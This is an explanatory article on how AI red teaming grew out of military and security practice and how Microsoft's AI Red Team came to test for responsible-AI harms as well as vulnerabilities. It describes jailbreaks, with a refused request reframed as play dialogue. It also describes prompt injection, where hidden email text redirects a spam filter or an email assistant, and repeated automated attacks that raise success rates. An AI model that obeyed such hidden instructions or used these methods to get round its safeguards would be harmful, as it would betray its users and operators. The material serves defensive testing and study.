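# Responsible-AI harm testing in AI red teams that began in security

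## Security red teams and responsible-AI testing before they met

A red team plays the adversary against its own side's plans or systems to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. An AI red team probes AI systems for security vulnerabilities, harmful behaviour or both, though looking for both is recent. Several companies, of which Microsoft is the best documented, founded AI red teams to find security vulnerabilities and later asked them to look for responsible-AI (RAI) harms as well. An RAI harm is damage from what an AI system says or does, such as bias, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Security testing and RAI testing developed separately, and the people who did them had different ideas of what counts as a finding.

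### From war games to computer networks

The name "red team" dates from the Cold War. Micah Zenko, author of a 2015 book on red teams, traced it to simulations from the early 1960s that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed and the Pentagon used to weigh strategic decisions. Google's *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) quotes him on red standing for the Soviet Union. In a typical exercise, a blue team representing the United States defended against the red team. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), Zenko also found a much older precedent in the Devil's Advocate, an office the Catholic Church created in the thirteenth century to challenge the case for a proposed saint.

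Military officers also played the enemy long before the term "red team" existed. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board task force report for the US Department of Defense (DoD), includes as a historical case a series of war games at the Naval War College between 1923 and 1935. The games showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently, when the technology was still too immature to establish this at sea, and they influenced what the Navy bought.

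The task force used the term "red team" broadly, to include surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who criticise an organisation's assumptions, and advisory boards that offer an independent opinion. In its account, an organisation sets up all of these groups to challenge its own plans. Computer security mostly adopted the surrogate adversary role, and the task force mentioned attacks on computer systems as one of several settings for it.

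The task force also acknowledged that red teams often fail. Some try to guess what their sponsor wants to hear, and others are so far removed from the decisions that nobody acts on their work. Since the early 1970s, a Navy programme had looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The task force thought it had lasted partly because its members could see the details of the submarine programme, were free to criticise it, and answered to a senior official outside its management. By contrast, the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large joint experiment, had promised the opposing force some free play. That force's commander complained afterwards, and the task force agreed that the organisers had scripted events so heavily that the exercise was more a demonstration than an experiment.

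Organisations were attacking their own computers to test security by the 1970s. In 1974 the US Air Force published an analysis of Multics, an operating system it was considering for a data centre that would handle both Secret and Top Secret material. *Multics security evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 2002), a later reprint of that analysis, reports the results of a "penetration exercise" against the system. The evaluators found vulnerabilities, even though Multics was, as Karger (2002) recalled, the most secure operating system then available in the industry.

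In June 1997 the Defense Department ran Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that involved intelligence agencies, the State and Justice Departments, and civilian power and communications companies. A red team from the National Security Agency played hostile North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. According to the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents, the exercise led directly to what eventually became US Cyber Command.

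### What a cyber red team does

A cyber red team emulates attackers against an organisation's networks, software and people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The team chooses an opponent, such as a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, and works as that opponent would. According to Fabian and Crisp, Google's security red team copies the adversary's motives, strategies and goals, and even its preferred tools.

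A security red team might aim to reach the payroll system. The team first gets into one computer, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password. From there it explores the network and searches the computer for passwords to other machines, repeating this on each new machine until it reaches payroll or the defenders remove it. The results of the exercise include the route the team took and whether, and how soon, the defenders noticed.

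An exercise like this could do damage, so the red team and the managers who commissioned it first agree on rules of engagement. These list the systems the team must leave alone, the methods it may use, how much damage it may cause and whom to call if something goes wrong. Members who try to enter a building often carry a letter of authorisation in case a guard stops them. The defenders are the blue team, as in the war games. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, they must defend against attacks over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions, while a neutral white team helps set and monitor the rules.

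A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. The University at Albany (2019) defines it as testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The defenders usually know about the test and receive a list of the ways in. A red team pursues a goal across the whole organisation, including its staff and sometimes its buildings, and usually gives the defenders no warning. A company might use a penetration test to look for holes in its new web shop, and a red team to find out whether anyone would notice an intruder in its network.

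The boundary between red teaming and penetration testing has never been very firm. In the Multics "penetration exercise", specialists attacked one system, which most people today would call a penetration test. The University at Albany's definition of red teaming covers "any activities involving the simulation of adversary decisions or behaviors", provided that someone measures the results and uses them to improve defences. Many penetration tests would meet that definition. Fabian and Crisp, however, list penetration testing as a separate practice, one of several that an organisation needs alongside red teaming.

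Both kinds of tester look for the same thing. Security specialists define their subject by three properties that a system and its data ought to keep:

- **Confidentiality** means that only people with permission can read the data. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records breaks it.
- **Integrity** means that only people with permission can change the data or the system. A student who gets into the school's database and raises his own grade breaks it.
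- **Availability** means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who floods a shop's website with junk traffic until it goes down breaks it.

A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone has to exploit the weakness to cause harm, and the tester's job is to exploit it first.

### Responsible-AI work

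Work on responsible AI started from failures that happened without an attacker. In 2015 Google's image recognition tagged photographs of Black people as "gorillas". *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) places this in a long history of technology companies causing unintentional harm, which researchers and policymakers have worked to counteract. It also names data labelling, content moderation and algorithmic auditing as existing practices related to AI red teaming. Auditing, moderation and company ethics reviews are all part of the responsible-AI tradition.

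In a fairness audit, an auditor, such as an academic or a company's own researcher, runs a system on examples sorted by group and compares the error rates. For example, a program that screens job applications might reject 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. The auditor would report that gap, which exists even when nobody is attacking the system. The auditor also has to decide which gap matters, because a system can have equal error rates of one kind and unequal rates of another, and no technical standard settles which kind is worse.

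Content moderation produced written rules about what people may post on a platform, and decisions under those rules. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, say that social media companies discovered they needed moderators after unpleasant surprises, often through user complaints or press coverage. Many companies first used their own engineers and other employees. The main early rule was "Feel bad? Take it down", which left decisions to moderators' instincts. Over time the companies settled on a fairly stable list of categories to police, including hate speech, harassment, graphic violence, sexual content, self-harm, terrorism and misinformation, and they hired large numbers of contingent workers to do it. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to this material caused these workers psychological harm.

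Companies held ethics reviews internally, usually before a product's release. A committee, which might include researchers, lawyers and policy staff, questioned the product team about its plans. The review usually produced an impact assessment, a document in which the team states who will use the system, who else it will affect, what could go wrong for them and what the team intends to do about it. An assessment for the job-screening program would list rejected applicants as affected people, although they never use the software, and might commit the team to a fairness audit before launch.

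None of these people had to imagine an attacker or copy an attacker's tools, because the harm came from the system's ordinary operation or from what some users posted for others to see. Moderators were a partial exception, since many of the people whose posts they judged broke the rules on purpose and some tried to evade them. But moderators were employed to judge what users posted, not to pose as offenders and test whether the rules held.

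Reviewers using this approach tended to find the harms they already had in mind. Gillespie and colleagues argue that platforms relying on their own employees often underestimated the harms to women, to marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and to people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities. They draw on earlier studies rather than new measurements, but the claim is plausible, since an engineer who has never been the target of a slur may not recognise it as one.

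### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and benign users

Two terms that came with language models are needed to follow the later history. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. For example, someone whose request a chatbot has refused might ask for the same material as dialogue in a play. Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. In an example from Fabian and Crisp, a fraudster adds a paragraph to an email, invisible to the recipient, that instructs an AI spam filter to classify the message as legitimate.

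A benign user encounters a failure without trying to cause one. One example is the Air Canada customer who relied on a false claim by the airline's support chatbot. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. An auditor or ethics committee would have considered such users from the start, but a cyber red team had little reason to because its job was to emulate attackers.

### Red teaming for AI in 2018

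*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2017 and was published the following February by 26 authors from universities, research institutes, companies and advocacy groups. They considered only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine the security of others. Work on the social effects of AI, they wrote, had so far paid more attention to unintentional problems such as algorithmic bias. Their distinction between deliberate and unintentional harm was much the same as the one between security red teaming and responsible-AI testing, and their report dealt with the security side.

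"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four main recommendations, one of which was to find good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them into AI. Red teaming came first on its list of practices to borrow. The main text recommends that AI developers prioritize extensive red teaming, especially for critical systems, and use it against both security weaknesses and "safety issues". The executive summary is less firm, presenting red teaming only as something to "explore and potentially implement".

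They meant something close to a cyber red team. In an appendix they describe security experts, members of the organisation or both, who plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's own systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, while a blue team may respond. They thought red teaming especially suitable for AI-assisted hacking and defence, and for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning algorithms. One such attack slightly alters an image so that a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat. Researchers had published many theoretical attacks of this kind, but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had, in the authors' words, "only just begun".

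The phrase "safety issues" leaves room for more, and the authors added that red teaming of AI technologies more broadly seemed generally beneficial. They did not describe a broader exercise, but in an appendix they asked who should run such exercises, what skills the work requires, and whether red teams can find most serious vulnerabilities or AI systems offer too many places to attack. They also asked how red teaming might extend to what they called political security, which covered propaganda, surveillance and faked video. Even there, they had in mind an opponent who meant to do harm.

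## How Microsoft's AI Red Team took on harm testing

Microsoft's AI Red Team began as a group of security specialists who attacked the company's machine-learning systems, much as Brundage and colleagues were recommending at about the same time. Five years later it was also testing whether a chatbot would stereotype people or glorify violence in conversation with an ordinary customer. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team and was still leading it in 2026, has recounted this history several times, and his colleagues have added to it in a research paper, blog posts and interviews. Almost all of the evidence therefore comes from Microsoft employees. Their accounts are consistent on the order of events but differ on a few dates.

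### The first remit

Microsoft gave 2018 as the AI Red Team's founding year in an August 2023 blog post, as did Siva Kumar in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, his April 2025 column for SC Media. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, gives 2019. That date may also come from Microsoft, since the website of ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, has a version of a 2024 Microsoft story with 2019 where Microsoft's own copy has 2018. The discrepancy matters little because all the accounts describe the same early work.

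Microsoft's AI Red Team first looked for ordinary security vulnerabilities and tried evasion attacks on classical machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft. A classical model does one fixed job, such as sorting email into spam and not spam, and outputs a label or a score. An evasion attack alters the input so that the model gives the wrong label.

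According to CSO Online, the team was largely concerned at this stage with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine-learning systems. Siva Kumar gave examples of the team's questions in Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022). They included whether an outsider could steal a model or reconstruct the private data Microsoft had trained it on, and whether the model would reveal personal information if someone pushed it.

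Amanda Minnich, a member of the team, told Tech Brew about an operation in which she had to break into a Microsoft partner's complex machine-learning system with only a single block of code to go on. She tried to confuse the system with one image, then with several. She finally gained control by replaying a sequence of images in a loop, the way robbers in films replace a live security feed with old footage.

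Siva Kumar has described another early operation, against a cloud service that used machine learning to help run customers' virtual machines. The team found requests that would make the service place the team's machines where they slowed down other customers. It demonstrated this on an offline copy, so no real customers were affected. He has said that results like this ended doubts inside Microsoft about whether the company needed an AI red team.

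In both cases, nothing would go wrong unless somebody attacked the system. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating hostile states and "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled groups that stay inside a network for a long time. His column describes the team's mandate more broadly, as using any means necessary to make AI systems fail. That would cover a chatbot that insults its users, but the early operations he and Minnich have described include nothing like that.

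### A vocabulary for failures, and tools for security staff

Microsoft had a category for machine learning failures that involve no attacker. In December 2019 it announced a set of papers written with the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society. Microsoft said the many existing papers on how machine learning fails were hard to use because their terminology was so inconsistent. One of the new papers, "Failure Modes in Machine Learning", sorted failures into intentional ones, which an adversary causes, for example by copying a company's model, and unintentional ones, which happen without an adversary, as when a model trained on daylight photographs makes mistakes at night.

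This division resembles the one Brundage and colleagues had drawn between malicious use and accidental problems. The taxonomy sorted failures by their cause, whereas an RAI harm is defined by the damage, so the taxonomy is weak evidence that the security team planned to take on responsible AI. A chatbot might produce hate speech because a user tricked it, which would be an intentional failure, or because a customer asked an innocent question, which would be an unintentional one. Many unintentional failures, such as a blurred photograph that a model cannot classify, have nothing to do with bias or offensive content. With the taxonomy, Microsoft's security staff had terms for failures without an attacker some years before the team routinely tested for them. Microsoft still listed it among the AI Red Team's online documentation in January 2026.

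The team's early tools were for security staff. In October 2020 Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and other partners released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, a framework to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. According to Microsoft's August 2023 post, the team created and released Counterfit, which automates security tests of AI systems, in 2020, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* (2026) dates its publication to 2021. Microsoft released a framework for assessing the security risks of AI systems in 2021. Its material for security staff also included a bug bar, which is a table that assigns severities to attacks on machine learning.

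Tech Brew's article appeared in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it is useful as an account written without hindsight. A board of executives from different parts of Microsoft governed the red team, and projects usually took six weeks to three months. One member might examine open-source software for vulnerabilities while another tried to extract private data from the model, and engineers turned what they learned into toolkits. Siva Kumar, who called the field "an ocean of new vulnerabilities", stressed that the team looked at the training data, the surrounding software and the larger system as well as the model.

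The same article also covered ProFair, short for proactive algorithmic product fairness testing, a programme Anne Peckham managed in Google's central Responsible Innovation team. Her colleagues first considered who would use a product and what fairness concerns it raised, then tested it against characteristics such as religion, gender and sexual orientation. They might check whether an image classifier worked equally well on different skin tones. Sometimes they met to try to break a product, and one person would ask the others to reproduce a worrying result in another way. Tech Brew described both groups as AI red teams, though Google's did harm testing from within a responsible-AI department and Microsoft's did security testing.

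### GPT-4 and Bing Chat

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that application security was still the team's main work in 2021. Siva Kumar dates the change to when the team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. In his column, he writes that the team's tools, taxonomy of failures and processes stopped working. He told CSO Online that the team's tool "broke" and that the attacks the team had developed against earlier systems had no effect on language models.

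He does not go into the technical reasons, but some are easy to see. A program that automates evasion attacks changes an input repeatedly until the model's label flips, and the program can detect the flip itself. A language model writes open-ended text rather than a label, so a person or another program has to read the reply and judge whether the attack worked.

That judgement soon involved harmful content. Siva Kumar recalls a joke among AI red teamers that everyone now knew how to make methamphetamine and hotwire a car, because people who published early jailbreaks used such answers to prove that they worked. A security specialist testing a model's defences therefore had to decide which answers were harmful, as content moderators had been doing for years. This seems to explain why security testing and harm testing came together better than a change in ethical views does, although Siva Kumar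 does not put it in those terms. He says that the team had to reconsider what attacking an AI system means, who the attacker is and what damage an attack can do.

The account is a recollection, and Microsoft has not published a test in which the old tools fail against GPT-4. But it fits with what other members of the team have said. In slides for a security conference, Bryan (2024), the team's technical lead, contrasted the "mature toolkit and processes" of traditional red teaming with the rapidly changing ones of AI red teaming.

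In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a version of its search engine with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. According to Microsoft, responsible-AI specialists had already red teamed GPT-4 itself. Dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company then spent hundreds of hours before the release probing the whole search product for both kinds of risk, in addition to the company's usual software security work. Microsoft used the results to guide how it measured the risks and what safeguards it built.

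Taken literally, those figures come to only between a couple of hours and about a week of work for each expert. Soon after the release, users found that in long conversations the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for them, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the testers missed this behaviour or reported it and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

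### How the two groups came together

*Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 story by Ray on Microsoft's news site, gives the fullest account of the merger. Ray writes that Siva Kumar had put together a conventional team of cybersecurity experts. At the same time, Forough Poursabzi of Aether, Microsoft's group for AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research, was leading researchers from around the company. They studied whether generative AI could cause harm, either through deliberate misuse or through flaws that developers had overlooked in training and evaluation. The groups "quickly realized they'd be stronger together" and formed a broader red team, which added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

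Ray does not say when the groups merged. Tech Brew's interviews place the merger after mid-2022, when Siva Kumar was still describing a security team. Microsoft's August 2023 post treats joint work as normal and lists Poursabzi as a contributor. The preparation of GPT-4 and Bing Chat fell between those dates, so the groups probably started working together in earnest then. "Quickly" may also overstate the pace, since Siva Kumar said in 2023 that it had taken time to make the case inside Microsoft for a team that looked for both kinds of failure.

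The merger gave the security team more colleagues and a wider brief, but measuring harms and writing policy about them stayed with other teams. Ray explains that the red team sends the problems it finds to a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious each threat is, and other groups then deal with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe working with the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules for responsible AI.

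### The "umbrella term"

In an August 2023 post, Microsoft announced that AI red teaming was "now an umbrella term for probing both security and RAI outcomes". Its security examples included theft of the underlying model and prompt injection, and its responsible-AI (RAI) examples included stereotyping and the glorification of violence. Microsoft wrote the post for security professionals, to show them how the new work overlapped with the red teaming they knew.

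Microsoft made two further changes to the traditional idea of a red team. First, it made the experience of ordinary users part of the red team's job. The company explained that a traditional security red team mostly plays malicious adversaries, but the testers of Bing Chat had also looked at what regular users might encounter. Second, it added accountability to the three properties that security specialists protect, writing that attacks and even harmless use could compromise the "integrity, confidentiality, availability, and accountability" of AI systems. Accountability in this sense is less precisely defined than the other three, because a tester can show that a thief has copied a file but needs some standard of acceptable behaviour to show that a company has failed to answer for what its chatbot wrote.

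The post is somewhat inconsistent about how security and responsible AI fit together. In one place, AI red teaming covers both. In another, security testing is one part of a larger responsible-AI red teaming effort, organised around Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The second description makes sense because security is part of one of those principles. On that reading, the security specialists had joined the responsible-AI programme as much as the other way round.

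In January 2025 Microsoft said its team was among the first in the industry to test for security and responsible-AI problems together, which is hard to dispute. In his column, Siva Kumar goes further and calls the 2018 group the industry's first red team focused on AI. That claim rests on his word, although Tech Brew dated the AI red teams at large technology companies from 2019 and did not mention an earlier one.

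### PyRIT

The team built the Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT) for its own use, to replace the tools GPT-4 had made useless, and released it as open-source software in 2024. El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026) quotes Siva Kumar explaining that the team wanted something practical because an engineer who receives a fifty-page document on how to implement the company's principles will feel overwhelmed.

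PyRIT lets testers use one language model to attack another. When the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, it used PyRIT to generate more than two million conversations in which an attacking model tried to trick GPT-5. The attacks ran for days and tried combinations that Siva Kumar's team believes a person would never have thought of. El País took the two million figure from Microsoft and did not report how many of the attacks succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure how safe GPT-5 was.

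PyRIT's code is public, which makes it one of the few parts of this history that outsiders can examine directly. Help Net Security reported that it had over a hundred external contributors by May 2026. That month the team released two more tools, RAMPART and Clarity. RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT, lets developers write a test for a particular attack and run it automatically whenever they change an AI agent's code. Because a model may respond differently each time, they can repeat the test and set the proportion of runs that must succeed. Clarity takes engineers through questions about a design before they build it, and uses several AI reviewers to look for possible failures from different perspectives, including security and human factors.

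Siva Kumar told Help Net Security that Microsoft's AI incident responders used RAMPART to create 100 variants of a reported vulnerability and check their fixes against all of them. He said this took hours and would have taken the company's experts weeks, but he gave no measurements.

### What the numbers show

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* lists the products as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters of the products were therefore software built around a model.

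Bullwinkel and colleagues also chart the shares of operations that probed for RAI harms and for security vulnerabilities in each year from 2021 to 2024. The work starts mainly as application security, and harms take up more of it in later years, though the team continues to look for security vulnerabilities. The chart does not show how many problems of each kind the team found or how serious they were. A rise in the share of harm testing could reflect a change in Microsoft's products as easily as a change in its priorities, because products that generate text for millions of people give testers more harms to look for than the classical models of 2018 did.

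Microsoft's shorter accounts give an earlier starting date than the paper does. In a January 2025 post, Microsoft said the team had tested over 100 generative AI products "since 2018", and Siva Kumar's column also counts from that year. The paper's date of 2021 is more likely, because the team spent its first years on classical models. El País was still reporting "more than 100" products in March 2026, almost a year and a half after the paper's cut-off, so the public figure is probably out of date.

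The figure of 100 products is hard to judge without knowing how many Microsoft could have tested. In 2022 the company declined to tell Tech Brew what percentage of projects went to the red team or how it chose them. Siva Kumar has since claimed that the team tested every flagship model available through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, every flagship Copilot and every release of Phi, a family of small models. This would be impressive coverage of the best-known products, but Microsoft decides which products are flagships, and no outsider has checked the claim.

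The team may well have the power to block a release, but the evidence for this also comes from Microsoft. In 2023 the company committed itself to independent red teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment. The red team belongs to Microsoft, so "independent" here means independent of the people who build the product. Siva Kumar told El País that if his team finds serious unmitigated risks, the product does not launch until they are resolved. Microsoft would not tell the newspaper how many people work on the team, whether it had ever stopped a product, or which one.

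### The team in 2026

According to a 2026 CSO Online article, the team's remit is far broader than it was in 2018. Besides the original security work, it now covers misinformation, dangerous knowledge, manipulation and the behaviour of AI systems that act on their own. The team now has a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. It still imitates foreign governments, but also a character its members call a "teenager with a potty mouth", who has no technical skill and plenty of time. Microsoft still has a separate cyber red team, and the two increasingly work together.

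Some of the newer work concerns people in distress. Siva Kumar told El País that people use Copilot when they are very vulnerable, and in his column he gives the death of a pet as an example. A chatbot could make such a person feel worse or give bad medical advice, even if nobody attacks it. He admits that the industry knows more about handling security failures than psychological harms, because it has dealt with security failures for longer.

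Tori Westerhoff, who directs the team's operations with him, has a background in cognitive neuroscience and national security strategy. She told El País that her group uses a product in both intended and unintended ways to find the most extreme cases and help the product team reproduce and fix them. Microsoft says it uses people as well as automated attacks because subjects such as medicine need experts, the definition of a harm varies with language and political context, and only a person can judge whether a reply is disturbing. These reasons also explain whom the team hires. Its members together speak 17 languages and include military veterans and a former prisoner.

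Microsoft has since concluded that even a team like this is too narrow. In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argued that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, while finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can have.

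EXTRA has two parts. Under the first, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The laboratories do not have to produce particular results or serve the needs of Microsoft's products. Under the second, the company is building a network of outside specialists who will take part in red teaming where its own staff lack expertise, such as in a type of attack, a language, a culture or a technical field.

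Siva Kumar emphasizes harms in his case for the alliance, mentioning multilingual harms and patterns of abuse that differ between regions. The research he describes is more about cybersecurity. Some of the laboratories study how people can attack, manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said the partnership would draw attention to local risks in places with few resources. Whether that leads to more harm testing of Microsoft's own products will depend mostly on the network of specialists, which the company was still assembling when it made the announcement.

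## How testing for a harm differs from testing for a vulnerability

A team that looks for both vulnerabilities and harms needs a common way to record what it finds. Microsoft's AI Red Team breaks every finding down into a fixed set of parts, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. Most of it comes from security, but testers can also use it to record failures that nobody tried to cause.

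### Microsoft's ontology

The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the tester imitates. Tactics, techniques and procedures, a term from security, describe what the actor does in increasing detail. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as gaining access, and a technique is a method for that stage, such as a jailbreak. A procedure is the exact steps someone else would need to reproduce the result. The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the impact is the damage that follows.

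Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and shows the user a malicious link. The scammer is the actor and prompt injection is the technique. The weakness is that language models often can't tell their operator's instructions from the text they process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

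A cyber red team could record the same attack in much the same way. The main difference is that a cyber red team can assume the actor is an attacker, while Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their framework "does not assume adversarial intent", so the actor can also be a benign user. If the framework required an attacker, a tester who found a chatbot stereotyping people in reply to ordinary questions would have no actor to record.

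They also advise testers to start planning an operation from the impact. Testers first ask what damage the product could do where people will use it, then look for ways that damage could happen. The same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. Testers who started from a list of attacks instead would mostly find the harms that attacks cause.

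### A flaw in a video service and a biased image generator

In one operation, the team examined an application that processed video with generative AI. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, which exposed it to server-side request forgery. This flaw lets attackers make a server send requests for them, including to internal systems they cannot reach directly.

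In another operation the team checked a text-to-image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders of the people in the pictures by hand.

| Part of the ontology | Video service | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Adversarial user | Average user |
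| Tactics and techniques | Scan the service, exploit a public-facing application, gain higher privileges | Ordinary access to the model |
| Procedure | Upload a malicious video file and watch for replies that reveal internal resources | Send each gender-neutral prompt 50 times and label the pictures |
| Weakness | Server-side request forgery | Model bias |
| Impact | Unauthorised privilege escalation | Content that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

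Customers who upload holiday films to the video service will never trigger its flaw, because that takes a malicious file. The image generator's bias affects anyone who asks for a picture of an office. The security tester therefore has to work out what a clever opponent would do, while the harm tester has to guess what ordinary people will type.

The two failures also differ in whether they repeat. Conventional software generally gives the same output for the same input, as Microsoft has pointed out, so one successful attack on the video service is enough to prove the flaw. The image generator draws a different picture each time, and one picture of a male boss and a female secretary is not a failure. The bias lies in the proportions, which is why the testers needed 50 pictures. Even 50 is a small sample. If a generator drew male and female bosses equally often, 50 pictures would contain 18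 to 32 male bosses about 97% of the time, so a moderate bias could pass for chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues publish four representative pictures but not the counts, so readers cannot tell how lopsided the results were.

The testers traced the video flaw to a particular component, and security specialists have already catalogued that type of flaw. For the image generator, the recorded weakness is "model bias", which nearly restates the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt produces a harmful response, they often don't know why it did or which other prompts would do the same.

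Testers can tell whether the video service failed without a policy, because its reply either reveals internal resources or does not. To judge the image generator, they need a standard for how many of the bosses it depicts should be women, and reasonable people might disagree about whether that should be half or the share in the actual workforce. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harm can be highly subjective and that testers need detailed policy to judge it. Labelling the images also takes judgement, since the testers had to infer gender from appearance.

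The video service's engineers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Testers could confirm the repair by sending the same file again. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe a fix for the image generator. For generative AI in general, Microsoft recommends combining partial measures, such as classifiers that flag harmful content and changes to the standing instructions developers give the model. These can make a failure rarer but can also introduce new ones. A generator told to vary the people it draws might do so even in a picture of a real historical event. The team therefore alternates testing and mitigation in what it calls break-fix cycles.

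These two cases differ more than security and harm findings usually do, because the video flaw was in conventional software and the bias was in a model. Prompt injection is a security problem, but it may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and it has no complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers must assume that a language model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. So whether a failure repeats, has a known cause and can be fixed depends largely on whether it is in a model or in conventional software. Even within a model, harm testing differs from security testing because there may be no attacker and someone has to decide what counts as harm.

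### How many tries are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a certain question 2% of the time. The chance that 50 tries in a row go well is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a tester who asks the question 50 times has about a 64% chance of seeing the failure at least once. In general, if a failure has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching the 2% failure needs 149 tries.

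The same formula shows that if 50 tries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. At a rate of 5.8%, 50 good replies in a row would happen 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out lower rates at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of tries gives roughly the highest rate the test can't rule out. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a thousand replies, testers would need about 3,000 tries without one.

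These calculations assume that the tries are independent and that the prompt and the product stay the same. Real users will word the question in ways the testers did not think of, and developers often change a product after testing. Fifty tries without a harmful response are therefore weaker evidence about the product than about the one prompt tested.

Repetition can also make a weak attack look strong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model. The earlier study had reported an attack success rate of 31% with one try per prompt. With 50 tries per prompt, and the model set to give highly varied answers, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored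 below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges to decide which attempts succeeded, but much of a jailbreak's apparent strength may come from counting the best of many tries.

A failure rate also means different things for benign users and attackers. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to reliably trigger a fault that would happen by accident once in a million times. They say this is why security specialists prefer to plan for the worst case, while people who work on accidents estimate probabilities. For benign users, the rate multiplied by the number of uses estimates how often the failure will happen. For a persistent attacker, the number of tries matters more. With a 2% success rate, 200 independent tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

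A person or an automated judge also has to count the failures, and their errors matter most when failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured failure rate as the rate of true positives plus the rate of false positives. Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate will be nearly 7%, and almost three-quarters of the flagged replies will be false alarms.

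The judge may also make different mistakes on different products. In one of their examples, two systems each fail half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also found problems with the prompts. The earlier study had labelled ten of them as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, but they considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

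### A user in distress

Most adults could label the pictures in the gender-bias test, but it is harder to judge how a chatbot should respond to someone who has lost a loved one or talks about self-harm. Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested chatbots' responses in long conversations in which the tester plays a person in distress. The ontology fits this case imperfectly, because the record lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, although a distressed person is not trying to evade anything.

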